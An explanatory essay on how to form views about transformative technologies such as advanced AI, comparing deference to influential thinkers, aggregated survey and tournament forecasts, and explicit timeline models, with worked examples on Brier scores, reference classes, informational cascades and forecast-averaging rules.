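# Expert opinion, forecast aggregation and theoretical models as ways to form views on transformative technology

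## What makes an unprecedented technology hard to forecast

Technology forecasting means estimating when a new technology will arrive and what it will do. Forecasters can usually start from how similar projects went. An estimate for a new drug trial or bridge, for example, can draw on thousands of earlier ones. But a few technologies have no close precedent, as was the case for nuclear weapons in 1939 and is the case for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) today.

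A *transformative technology* is one whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The wording comes from the definition of "transformative AI" in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The comparison is literal, so a technology with the impact of the smartphone would fall far short. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". The definition is also hard to apply even when understood correctly. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that nobody has spelled out what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on that scale. Forecasters therefore use a concrete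 stand-in, such as AI that can do a given share of human work at a given cost, and the choice of stand-in can move the forecast date by decades.

The main ways to form a view on an unprecedented technology are to adopt the judgement of an influential thinker, take a combined forecast from a survey or tournament, or use an explicit model of how the technology develops.

### One question, three answers

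Suppose the question is when AI will be able to do most paid work.

An influential thinker offers a probability, sometimes with a short reason. Late in 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. Adopting that number because it is Legg's, without checking his reasons, is deference. Someone could instead defer to Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

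In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people selected for high accuracy on many short-run questions. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) aggregates their differing forecasts, combining them into one by a stated rule, here the median. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

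An explicit model gives both a date and the assumptions behind it. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, starts from measurements by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task AI can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. Its model uses those measurements to set how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) is required for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group's forecasts had moved earlier still. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quoted its members as giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all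 white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

These forecasts are two decades apart, but they answer somewhat different questions. The panel's definition leaves out physical work and includes a cost limit, while the automated coder concerns one occupation. Wording alone can shift forecasts by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers taken in December 2024. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and that every occupation would be open to automation by 2098. The methods also overlap, since the AI Futures figures are its members' own forecasts, which draw on both the model and other evidence.

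### What the lack of precedent takes away

The most obvious difficulty is the lack of a base rate, the frequency with which events of a kind have happened. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of past fires by the number of houses. For an unprecedented technology, the number of past arrivals is zero, and it is unclear what to divide it by. Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating probabilities from sparse records, still requires a count of trials.

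Nobody has a track record of forecasting transformative technologies either, because nobody has forecast enough of them and seen the results. Forecasters do have records on related questions, but these may not carry over. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with some 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. The comparison covers a short period in which progress happened to be fast, so the ranking could change again. The same doubt applies to AI systems that make forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but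 researchers don't yet know how much worse they do on less ordinary ones.

An unprecedented technology is also hard to forecast because forecasters who are wrong about when it will arrive don't find out until the forecast has lost most of its use. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts the next morning, and forecasts on some AI questions can also be checked fairly soon. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025. He traced his slow forecasts to specific mistakes, including a habit of forecasting midway between the older, slower trend and the newer one, and reports that he did better afterwards.

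### The reference class problem

The *inside view* works from the details of the case itself. The *outside view* sets most of those details aside and asks how similar cases, called the *reference class*, turned out. The standard example of its success is correcting the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own projects will take, even after someone warns them. *The Outside View isn't magic* describes the correction as putting the project in the class of other projects and expecting their usual overruns. The term "outside view" has since spread to much weaker reasoning. *Taboo "Outside View"* lists trend extrapolation among the things people now call by that name, and argues that a proper reference class needs a large sample and a close analogy.

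An unprecedented technology belongs to many reference classes at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* explains that a finite body of data does not generally single out one of them, though the choice can change the estimate drastically. Placing advanced AI in three different classes illustrates the problem.

A forecaster who groups an unprecedented technology with past general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, will expect large effects that come slowly. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories made their big productivity gains from electric motors only in the 1920s. On this view, the large effects would come decades after the first working system.

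Grouping AI with failed predictions of revolutions suggests discounting forecasts about it. The anonymous AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The misses include claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is very small, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions. Todd looked at forecasts from panels and surveys over a recent period and found that they had underestimated progress, so even "recent predictions about AI" does not define a single reference class.

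The remaining reference class is changes in the growth rate of the world economy. Two large ones have occurred in roughly 12,000 years, one with farming and one with industry. If such changes are equally likely in every century, the chance of another in any given century is a little under 2%. But output took centuries to double in the farming era and now takes a few decades. Anyone who extrapolates that acceleration will expect the next change to come much sooner and have a much larger effect than electricity did.

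Experts are similarly divided. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how AI's impact will rank by 2040, and on average they gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level of the rise of humans. The spread can be far wider. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used different reference classes to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, and got starting values from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

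Choosing the best reference class means deciding which resemblance matters, for instance whether AI is more like a motor that firms must rebuild their factories around or more like an addition to the world's supply of researchers. The question is reasonable, but the answer depends on the details of AI, which the outside view was supposed to set aside. *Multitudinous outside views* also argues that choosing a class requires a prior idea of what counts as similar.

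### Scoring a probability

A forecast can be scored only after *resolution*, when a known outcome settles the question under rules fixed in advance. Many predictions can't be resolved this way. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but attaches no definition, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Without one, nobody will be able to score the prediction in a year's time. The report's previous ten predictions could be scored, and by its own assessment two were right, five partly right and three wrong.

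The *Brier score* is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, includes a real disagreement to which the score can be applied. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Another quarter gave 30%.

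| Stated probability | Score if AI solves one by 2040 | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.19² = 0.036 | 0.81² = 0.656 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.70² = 0.49 | 0.30² = 0.09 |

Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. A person who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

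The example also shows why the rules for resolving a question matter. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems. Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed the main independent technical checks, but that the institute awarding the prize had not yet recognised it. Whether the 81% group receives a score of 0.036 now depends on whose verdict counts under the question's rules.

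A single result is weak evidence about a forecaster. If an event happens, that favours someone who gave it an 81% chance over someone who gave it 30% by only 2.7 to 1. With many results, one can check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Someone who says 70% on ten questions, seven of which come out yes, is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Someone who said 90% on those seven and 10% on the other three would get a better score, 0.01, because the Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't.

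None of this is available for a question about 2060, because the formula requires an outcome and there isn't one yet. The Forecasting Research Institute works around this by asking what panelists will later agree on, which changes what the number means. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* recounts that the institute had to correct a report that presented such answers as plain probabilities. The average expert had estimated that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that a rapid-progress scenario best matched events, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

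### How to read a timeline

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined technology arrives. A forecaster can convey most of it with three dates, by which they think arrival has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. Forethought describes the timeline Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 10% date was 2027, his 50% date (the median) was 2030, and his 90% date was after 2050. The most likely single year was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

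"2030" is a poor summary of Kokotajlo's distribution. Most people who hear it will think of a few years either side, and they will call the forecast wrong if the technology hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, though the distribution made that as likely as not. The median also moves later as time passes without an arrival, which can look like backpedalling even when the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. The distribution gave 28% to the American presidential term ending in January 2029 and 35% to the next one. If the technology hasn't arrived by January 2029, removing the elapsed years and rescaling the remaining probabilities puts the new median at about the start of 2033.

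Medians also exaggerate disagreement. The Forethought essay gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, but its 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which covers most of Kokotajlo's range. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points instead of the median, such as experts' 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and 80% chance by 2103.

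Conditions attached to a date need the same care. The panel's 2050 assumes arrival before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Multiplying through gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date of even odds falls after 2050. (This is rough, because the product of two medians need not be any one panelist's view.)

### Three tests for a method

Since nobody can score the forecast that matters, people have to judge it more by the method used to make it. It helps to ask what information any method uses, what errors it tends to make, and how anyone would notice those errors.

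An influential thinker can consider almost any evidence, including unpublished results from inside a laboratory. Any errors are that person's own, and they are hard to locate when the thinker publishes a number without the reasoning. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how named researchers' median estimates have moved since 2023, but it does not show whether the newer estimates are more accurate.

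A panel combines many people's beliefs, so individual mistakes can cancel out, but shared mistakes will not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists two things that can skew a whole survey, who is in the sample and how the question frames the event. Asking the question in two forms exposes the framing problem, as it did when the two forms produced answers of 2042 and 2098.

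A model combines measurements with assumptions that connect them to the forecast date. The inputs may be off, or the structure may be wrong, which is *model error*. An outsider can check the model's intermediate steps against data long before the forecast date, but the checks may conflict. In November 2026 Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the *AI 2027* scenario with OpenAI's records of its own research work. The length of task that AI completed with 80% success had grown far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. That same month, thezvi reported, the AI Futures Project said that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario if METR was right that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times). The scenario could be too fast on one measure and too slow on the other, because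 Naam looked at task length at OpenAI and METR at the pace of progress at Anthropic.

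## Deferring to an influential thinker

Someone who defers to an influential thinker has to pick the thinker, work out what that thinker claims, and then convert the claim into a probability of their own. Picking well is hardest for the people who know the least about the subject, who also have the most reason to defer.

### Choosing the person

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) describes the problem of a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none they trust, so they can't check the experts' claims against what they already know. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can still use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. All five are weaker when the technology does not exist yet.

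A novice can rarely judge the arguments, because most of the premises are technical. Goldman suggests watching the exchange between experts instead. If one expert rebuts all the evidence the other offers, and the other never manages a rebuttal in return, that is some evidence that the first knows more. But a rebuttal about a machine nobody has built is often just another conjecture, and the exchange can go on for a very long time. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. The book version is 741 pages long (Garfinkel, 2022, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*), and well-informed readers still disagree about who won.

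Agreement from other experts counts for little if they got their view from the same source, and a novice often can't tell whether they did. Credentials show that the authorities in a field think someone has mastered its methods and basic facts, but it may be unclear which field an unprecedented technology belongs to. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, imagines someone asking in the early 1940s whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were on the way. Anyone who chose experts by the wording of the question would have asked specialists in explosives, who would generally have said no, rather than the Manhattan Project physicists, who were building the atomic bomb and would have said yes.

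Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could come from companies choosing more promising drugs to study. But with an unprecedented technology, it is hard to find anyone knowledgeable who has nothing at stake. Company leaders sell the technology they forecast. Independent researchers may have built a career or an institute on the belief that it is coming, and people who doubt that a technology matters rarely spend years studying it.

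Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. His example is the prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can say today whether it is correct, but any passer-by will be able to tell on the day. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that they are an expert without becoming one. The proven experts can then train others and vouch for them. Nobody has such a record for transformative technologies, so there are no proven experts to vouch for others.

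The remaining kind of expertise, which Goldman calls weak, is knowing the evidence, the arguments and who believes what. This knowledge is useful, but two people can both have it and forecast dates forty years apart. The later paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up on Goldman's problem, though it agrees that novices have little hope of settling the technical issue themselves.

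### Fame and accuracy

Most people defer to whoever they have heard of. The best evidence on whether that works comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and collected about 82,000 probabilities from them between the mid-1980s and 2003. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability for each.

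On average, the experts did about as well as someone who assigns equal probability to each of three possible outcomes, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. Specialists barely beat experts forecasting outside their own field. About 15% of the events that the experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi concludes from such evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. This doesn't hold for every subject, since the eclipse forecasters are clearly better than novices.

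Tetlock also found that the experts most in demand with the media were less accurate than their obscure colleagues. They tended to explain everything through one big idea and to be very sure of it. Journalists may prefer guests with a simple, confident story, or the attention may make people more confident. Either explanation is a reason to be wary of choosing a thinker by reputation. Goldman similarly warns that quick, polished answers in a debate can come from coaching instead of knowledge.

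Early success can mislead in the same way. If 1,000 people each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right. Those 31 will have an impressive record and, quite possibly, an audience. Nobody will consider the other 969 as thinkers to follow, so the audience can't easily see that luck explains the record.

It isn't obvious how far Tetlock's findings apply to technology. His experts answered questions that someone else had written, mostly about the next few years. An influential thinker on a new technology has often noticed the question before other people did, and Tetlock's scores do not measure that ability.

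### Finding out what the thinker means

After choosing a thinker to defer to, a person still has to establish what that thinker believes. One way to get this wrong is to overlook how the thinker defines terms. For example, adopting Shane Legg's probability of AGI by 2028 means little without knowing what Legg would count as AGI.

Numbers also change as people pass them on. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky, in the debate with Hanson, had suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. In the original exchange, quoted in a footnote to the same post, Hanson brought up the figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except for the tail end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work before that. Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore different from Garfinkel's summary of it, though still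 extreme, as Garfinkel says.

In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assumed that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI catastrophe at about 99.99%. Shah said he had this figure only second-hand, and when someone closer to Yudkowsky doubted it, Shah took the doubt seriously. The exact figure matters because the chance of survival is 100 times higher at 99% than at 99.99%.

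A thinker may also be reporting either an *independent impression*, which is what they would believe from their own reasoning alone, or an *all-things-considered view*, which also gives weight to what other people think. Someone can honestly have an independent impression that a claim is 90% likely and an all-things-considered view that it is 40% likely. Listeners can seldom tell from tone which one a speaker means, and if they take the 90% for the all-things-considered view, they will think the speaker more certain than they are.

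### Turning the claim into a probability

How far to move towards an expert's view depends partly on why the expert knows better. In a 2004 paper on credence and chance, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished database experts, who have more data, from analyst experts, who reason better from the same data.

Someone inside a laboratory who has seen unpublished results is a database expert. A reader who knows nothing that the insider doesn't can simply adopt the insider's probability. An analyst expert, such as a good forecaster working from public sources, may not know everything the reader knows, so the reader should ask what the forecaster would conclude after learning the rest. The distinction matters in a fast-moving field. If a laboratory publishes its results, the insider loses most of their advantage. The forecaster still reasons better than the reader, but may not have updated an old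 forecast.

*Epistemic modesty* (2017) starts with the purest case of disagreement, in which the other person is exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you are and shares your basic assumptions. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), argued that people should give such a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends judge a series of close horse races, and each starts out thinking the other equally good at it. They often disagree, and they never learn who won. If each could favour their own verdict every time, each could eventually conclude that the other was the worse judge, because the other had been "wrong" so often. That would be absurd, because neither has learned anything about who was right. Elga concludes that when you discover a disagreement, you should give yourself the same chance of being right as you would have given before you thought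 the matter through.

When peers state probabilities, the usual way to apply this is to average them. If Adam puts a proposition at 80% and Beatrice at 40%, both should move to 60%. Elga accepts that real disputes are messier, because two people who differ over a contested question usually differ over many related ones too, and each may have decided on those grounds that the other isn't a peer. Disputes about AI timelines are often like this. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2070 probably also disagree about what current systems can do, how research works and which past forecasts were good.

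A novice is not the expert's peer and has to treat the expert's claim as evidence, like an instrument reading. Suppose the novice starts with a 10% probability that some event will happen, and the expert says "yes" in 80% of cases where such an event happens and 30% of cases where it doesn't. In 1,000 such cases, the expert says "yes" in 80 of the 100 where the event happens and 270 of the 900 where it doesn't. The expert is therefore right in 80 of 350 "yes" answers, so hearing "yes" should raise the novice's probability from 10% to about 23%.

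Now suppose a second expert, equally reliable, also says "yes". What this adds depends on how the second expert came to say it.

| What the novice has heard | Probability of the event |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| "Yes" from one expert | 23% |
| "Yes" from a second who always repeats the first | 23% |
| "Yes" from a second who repeats the first half the time and otherwise judges independently | 29% |
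| "Yes" from a second who always judges independently | 44% |

Someone who hears a repeater and counts them as independent will nearly double their probability for no reason. Goldman proves more generally that a follower adds no evidence if they are as likely to agree with the leader when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right, even if they agree only 40% of the time. To add evidence, the second expert must have some chance of catching the first one's mistakes. They could do this by running an independent experiment, or by testing the first expert's reasons against objections the first had never considered.

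The calculation also depends heavily on the 30%, the expert's rate of false alarms. A single "yes" would take the novice to 47% if that rate were 10%, but only to 13% if it were 60%. Someone could look up the rate for a weather forecaster, but for a thinker who predicts that a new technology will transform the world, the novice has to guess it from a few old predictions about other things.

### How deference spreads

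Repeated opinions can do more damage when many people defer in turn. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this mechanism in 1992 and called it an informational cascade. In a simple version, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has a private hint that is right 60% of the time and sees the earlier choices, but not the hints behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own hint.

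Once one option is two choices ahead, everyone who follows will pick it, even if their own hint points the other way, because the earlier choices outweigh that hint. Their choices therefore add no new information. With hints this weak, the crowd settles on the wrong option about 31% of the time, however many people join. If 101 people each voted by their own hint, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Each person in the crowd does what is best given what they can see, but the group ends up with the judgement of its first few members.

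Something similar happens when people defer only partly. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight in turn, each mixing their own observation with the average guess so far. The more they rely on the average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the truth. By simple arithmetic, if everyone gives the average a 90% weighting, the first person's observation still makes up about two thirds of the crowd's average after 100 guesses, compared with 1% if nobody defers.

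The standard remedy is for people to report their independent impression separately from their all-things-considered view. In Lewis's example, Beatrice's own impression is 40%, but she hears Adam's 80%, moves to 60% and announces the 60%. Charlie, whose own impression is also 40%, averages their two figures with his and gets 60%. He has counted Adam one and a half times without knowing it, because Beatrice's figure already includes Adam's view. If she had announced her impression instead, Charlie would have got 53%. Lewis therefore recommends publishing the impression, which other people can combine, and mostly keeping the all-things-considered view for one's own decisions. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* traces the split between "impressions" and "beliefs" to an earlier post, written by Hal Finney in 2008.

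### How modest to be

Lewis thinks people should defer far more than they do. He would have a person give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other peer, and give more weight to the views of those who know better, even when they find their own argument completely convincing. His main reason is symmetry. An outsider who knew only that Adam and Beatrice were equally good judges would split the difference between them, and Adam has no better reason than the outsider to favour his own view. Averaging also reduces error. If people's errors are independent, the average of 10 judgements has about a third of the error of a single one, and the average of 100 has a tenth.

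He expects people to object that the experts in a field are biased. He grants that the experts may well be, but says critics must also show that they themselves are less biased or better informed. Amateurs can have the same political leanings as professional economists while knowing much less economics. Someone who thinks they have a decisive new argument can publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. If the experts don't, the argument was probably weaker than it seemed.

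Lewis admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as his, so by his own rule he should drop it. He makes an exception for modesty itself, which he concedes is inelegant. He also concedes that his method is harder to apply when there is no clear group of experts to defer to. In the explosives case, one has to judge whether the question is about explosives or physics, which already requires some understanding of the subject. He suggests checking whether members of one group change their minds after talking to the other, or what a third party with access to both groups decides.

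Yudkowsky took the opposite side in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is about when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. His main example is the Bank of Japan. He believed that its monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth, and that he could see this without being an economist. The modest response would be to look for reasons why the bank might be right, such as Japan's ageing population or its government debt. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning "modest epistemology" and rejects it as a general policy.

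In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from incentives that people can sometimes outdo the experts. It is very hard to beat the market price of a share, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by trading on it, and the trading removes the mistake. Nobody gets rich by correcting a central bank. He therefore advises people to ask what those in charge gain from being right, form a view on the particular case, and check it against events. His own example may fail that check. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that he was wrong about the Bank of Japan. Other readers have replied that the general argument doesn't depend on this example, which is true, though the book repeatedly uses it as proof that he can tell when to disagree with experts.

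Yudkowsky's test gives little reason to trust the consensus on when a transformative technology will arrive. An expert who says 2050 loses nothing for decades if the answer is 2030, and there is no large market in which someone with better information could profit by correcting them. But Lewis's question still has to be answered, because the lone thinker also won't get feedback for decades. Weak incentives are a reason to trust the experts less, but they don't by themselves show that any particular critic would do better.

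### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought that many people, especially newcomers, were adopting this view because Yudkowsky held it. He argued in a post that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

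Garfinkel offered six cases as evidence, which he acknowledged were cherry-picked. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build AI that surpassed humans around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate he expected a small group with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough, but progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also criticized Yudkowsky for treating early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, relying on a doubtful argument from decision theory, and never publicly reckoning with this record.

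Critics objected to Garfinkel's choice of examples. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he had long since disowned what he wrote in those years. One critic compared using it to digging up someone's school essays, and thought he could write an equally damaging post about any leading figure in the same community. The 2001 forecast included the caveat that it was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. Most of the later examples concerned questions that researchers still disagreed about, so counting them as mistakes assumed that Garfinkel's side was right.

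In reflections added to the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that it would be fair to call his main thesis "importantly under-supported". He said he had used the first examples that came to mind and might now leave out the one about decision theory. But he rejected the comparison with school essays, arguing that few young people conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. He added that the old forecast closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022.

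Garfinkel's cases show that Yudkowsky has raised false alarms. A novice can't use them to work out the false-alarm rate needed for the calculation above, because that rate also depends on how often Yudkowsky saw no danger and was right. The cases also don't show how often he was right when he raised the alarm. Garfinkel said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to judging thinkers by their prediction records. He argued that people who think about new subjects will make some bad predictions, and that those with spotless records have mostly made no large claims. Scoring public statements also favours people who report views adjusted for others' opinions over those who report their own impressions, so the community could end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident,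 but wanted readers to correct for that and still take the general direction of his thinking more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker is not necessarily a reliable one. The first person to take a theory seriously may have been right to do so and still be a poor judge of how likely it is, perhaps because they are attached to it.

Ngo and Shah then argued about whether the exact probabilities matter to someone making decisions. Shah gave the example of a funder choosing between AI and biological risks. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic helps in only one world in 10,000, so the value of that work falls 10,000-fold. If the chance is below 50%, the value falls by less than half. Ngo thought the mistake was to adopt single numbers from a thinker without sharing the thinker's other beliefs. He proposed giving each coherent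 worldview a share of the budget, to spend on whatever is most important under that worldview. On his rough figures, halving Yudkowsky's confidence and then giving the result 30% of the weight would only double the estimated value of a project based on Yudkowsky's ideas. Shah accepted that this was a reasonable way to defer, but he thought the weights still mattered, because cutting a thinker's share from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the money.

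## Combining many forecasts into one

Someone who doesn't know which thinker to trust can ask several and combine their answers, for instance by averaging them. Different sensible rules for combining the same forecasts can give very different numbers.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose three people forecast that a technology will arrive in 2030, 2036 and 2060, which averages out at 2042. If it arrives in 2040, their errors are 10, 4 and 20 years, and the average of their squared errors is 172. The average forecast is off by only 2 years, so its squared error is 4. The difference, 168, is exactly the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from 2042). The same identity holds for any set of numbers:

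squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The variance can't be negative, so the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the forecasters' average squared error. This applies to probabilities too, so a crowd's average probability gets a Brier score at least as good as its members' average score.

A crowd can still be badly wrong. If the technology arrives in 2070, the variance is still 168, but the average squared error is now 952, and the crowd misses by 28 years. The person who said 2060 misses by 10. Averaging beats picking a forecaster at random, but it doesn't always beat the best forecaster.

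### Why a larger crowd stops helping

Averaging works when some people's errors are too high and others' are too low. It works less well when people tend to miss in the same direction, which statisticians measure with the correlation *r* between their errors. If *n* forecasters all have errors of the same typical size, and every pair has correlation *r*, then averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

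*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation *r* of 0.3, the average of 10 forecasters is as accurate as the average of 2.7 independent ones, and 100 are equivalent to 3.3. Adding another 900 would raise that number by less than 0.1, because it can't exceed 1/*r*. The average of 100 forecasters still has more than half of one person's typical error, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent.

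Averaging forecasts does not remove a bias that all the forecasters share (Steyvers and Miller, 2014). People who forecast AI have often read the same benchmark results and the same few essays, so their errors are probably not independent.

Adding a weaker forecaster who thinks differently can therefore be better than adding another good one who thinks like the first. Suppose two equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of 0.8. Averaging their forecasts reduces the expected squared error by only 10% compared with using one alone. Averaging one of their forecasts with that of someone whose errors are typically 30% larger, but uncorrelated, reduces it by 33%.

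### Four rules and their assumptions

Suppose three people give a 1%, 10% and 50% chance that some technology will arrive by 2035. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three, and the median is the middle value. The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The cube root of the product of these odds is then converted back to a probability. *Extremizing* moves a combined forecast further from 50%, here by raising the combined odds to the power 1.5 before converting back.

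The table also gives the results when one of the forecasts changes.

| Rule | 1%, 10%, 50% | 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 1%, 10%, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 20% | 20% | 37% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9% | 2% | 32% |
| The same, extremized | 3% | 0.3% | 25% |

The arithmetic mean barely moves when the lowest forecast falls from 1% to 0.01%, even though that forecaster now thinks arrival is about a hundred times less likely. *Average probabilities, not log odds* still defends the mean. If one of several experts is right and the others have nothing to add, but you can't tell which is right, you should average their probabilities.

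The post also points out that the arithmetic mean keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%, and the median gives each 25%, which adds up to 75%. This matters for timelines, because a technology can first arrive in only one year. One commenter suggested rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The post's author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

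The geometric mean of odds treats an extreme probability as a sign of strong evidence. It also gives the same result whether people update on news before or after someone combines their forecasts, as long as they agree on how much the news should multiply the odds. The arithmetic mean doesn't. If the three people agree that some news should double the odds, it gives 29% when they update first and 34% when their forecasts are combined first.

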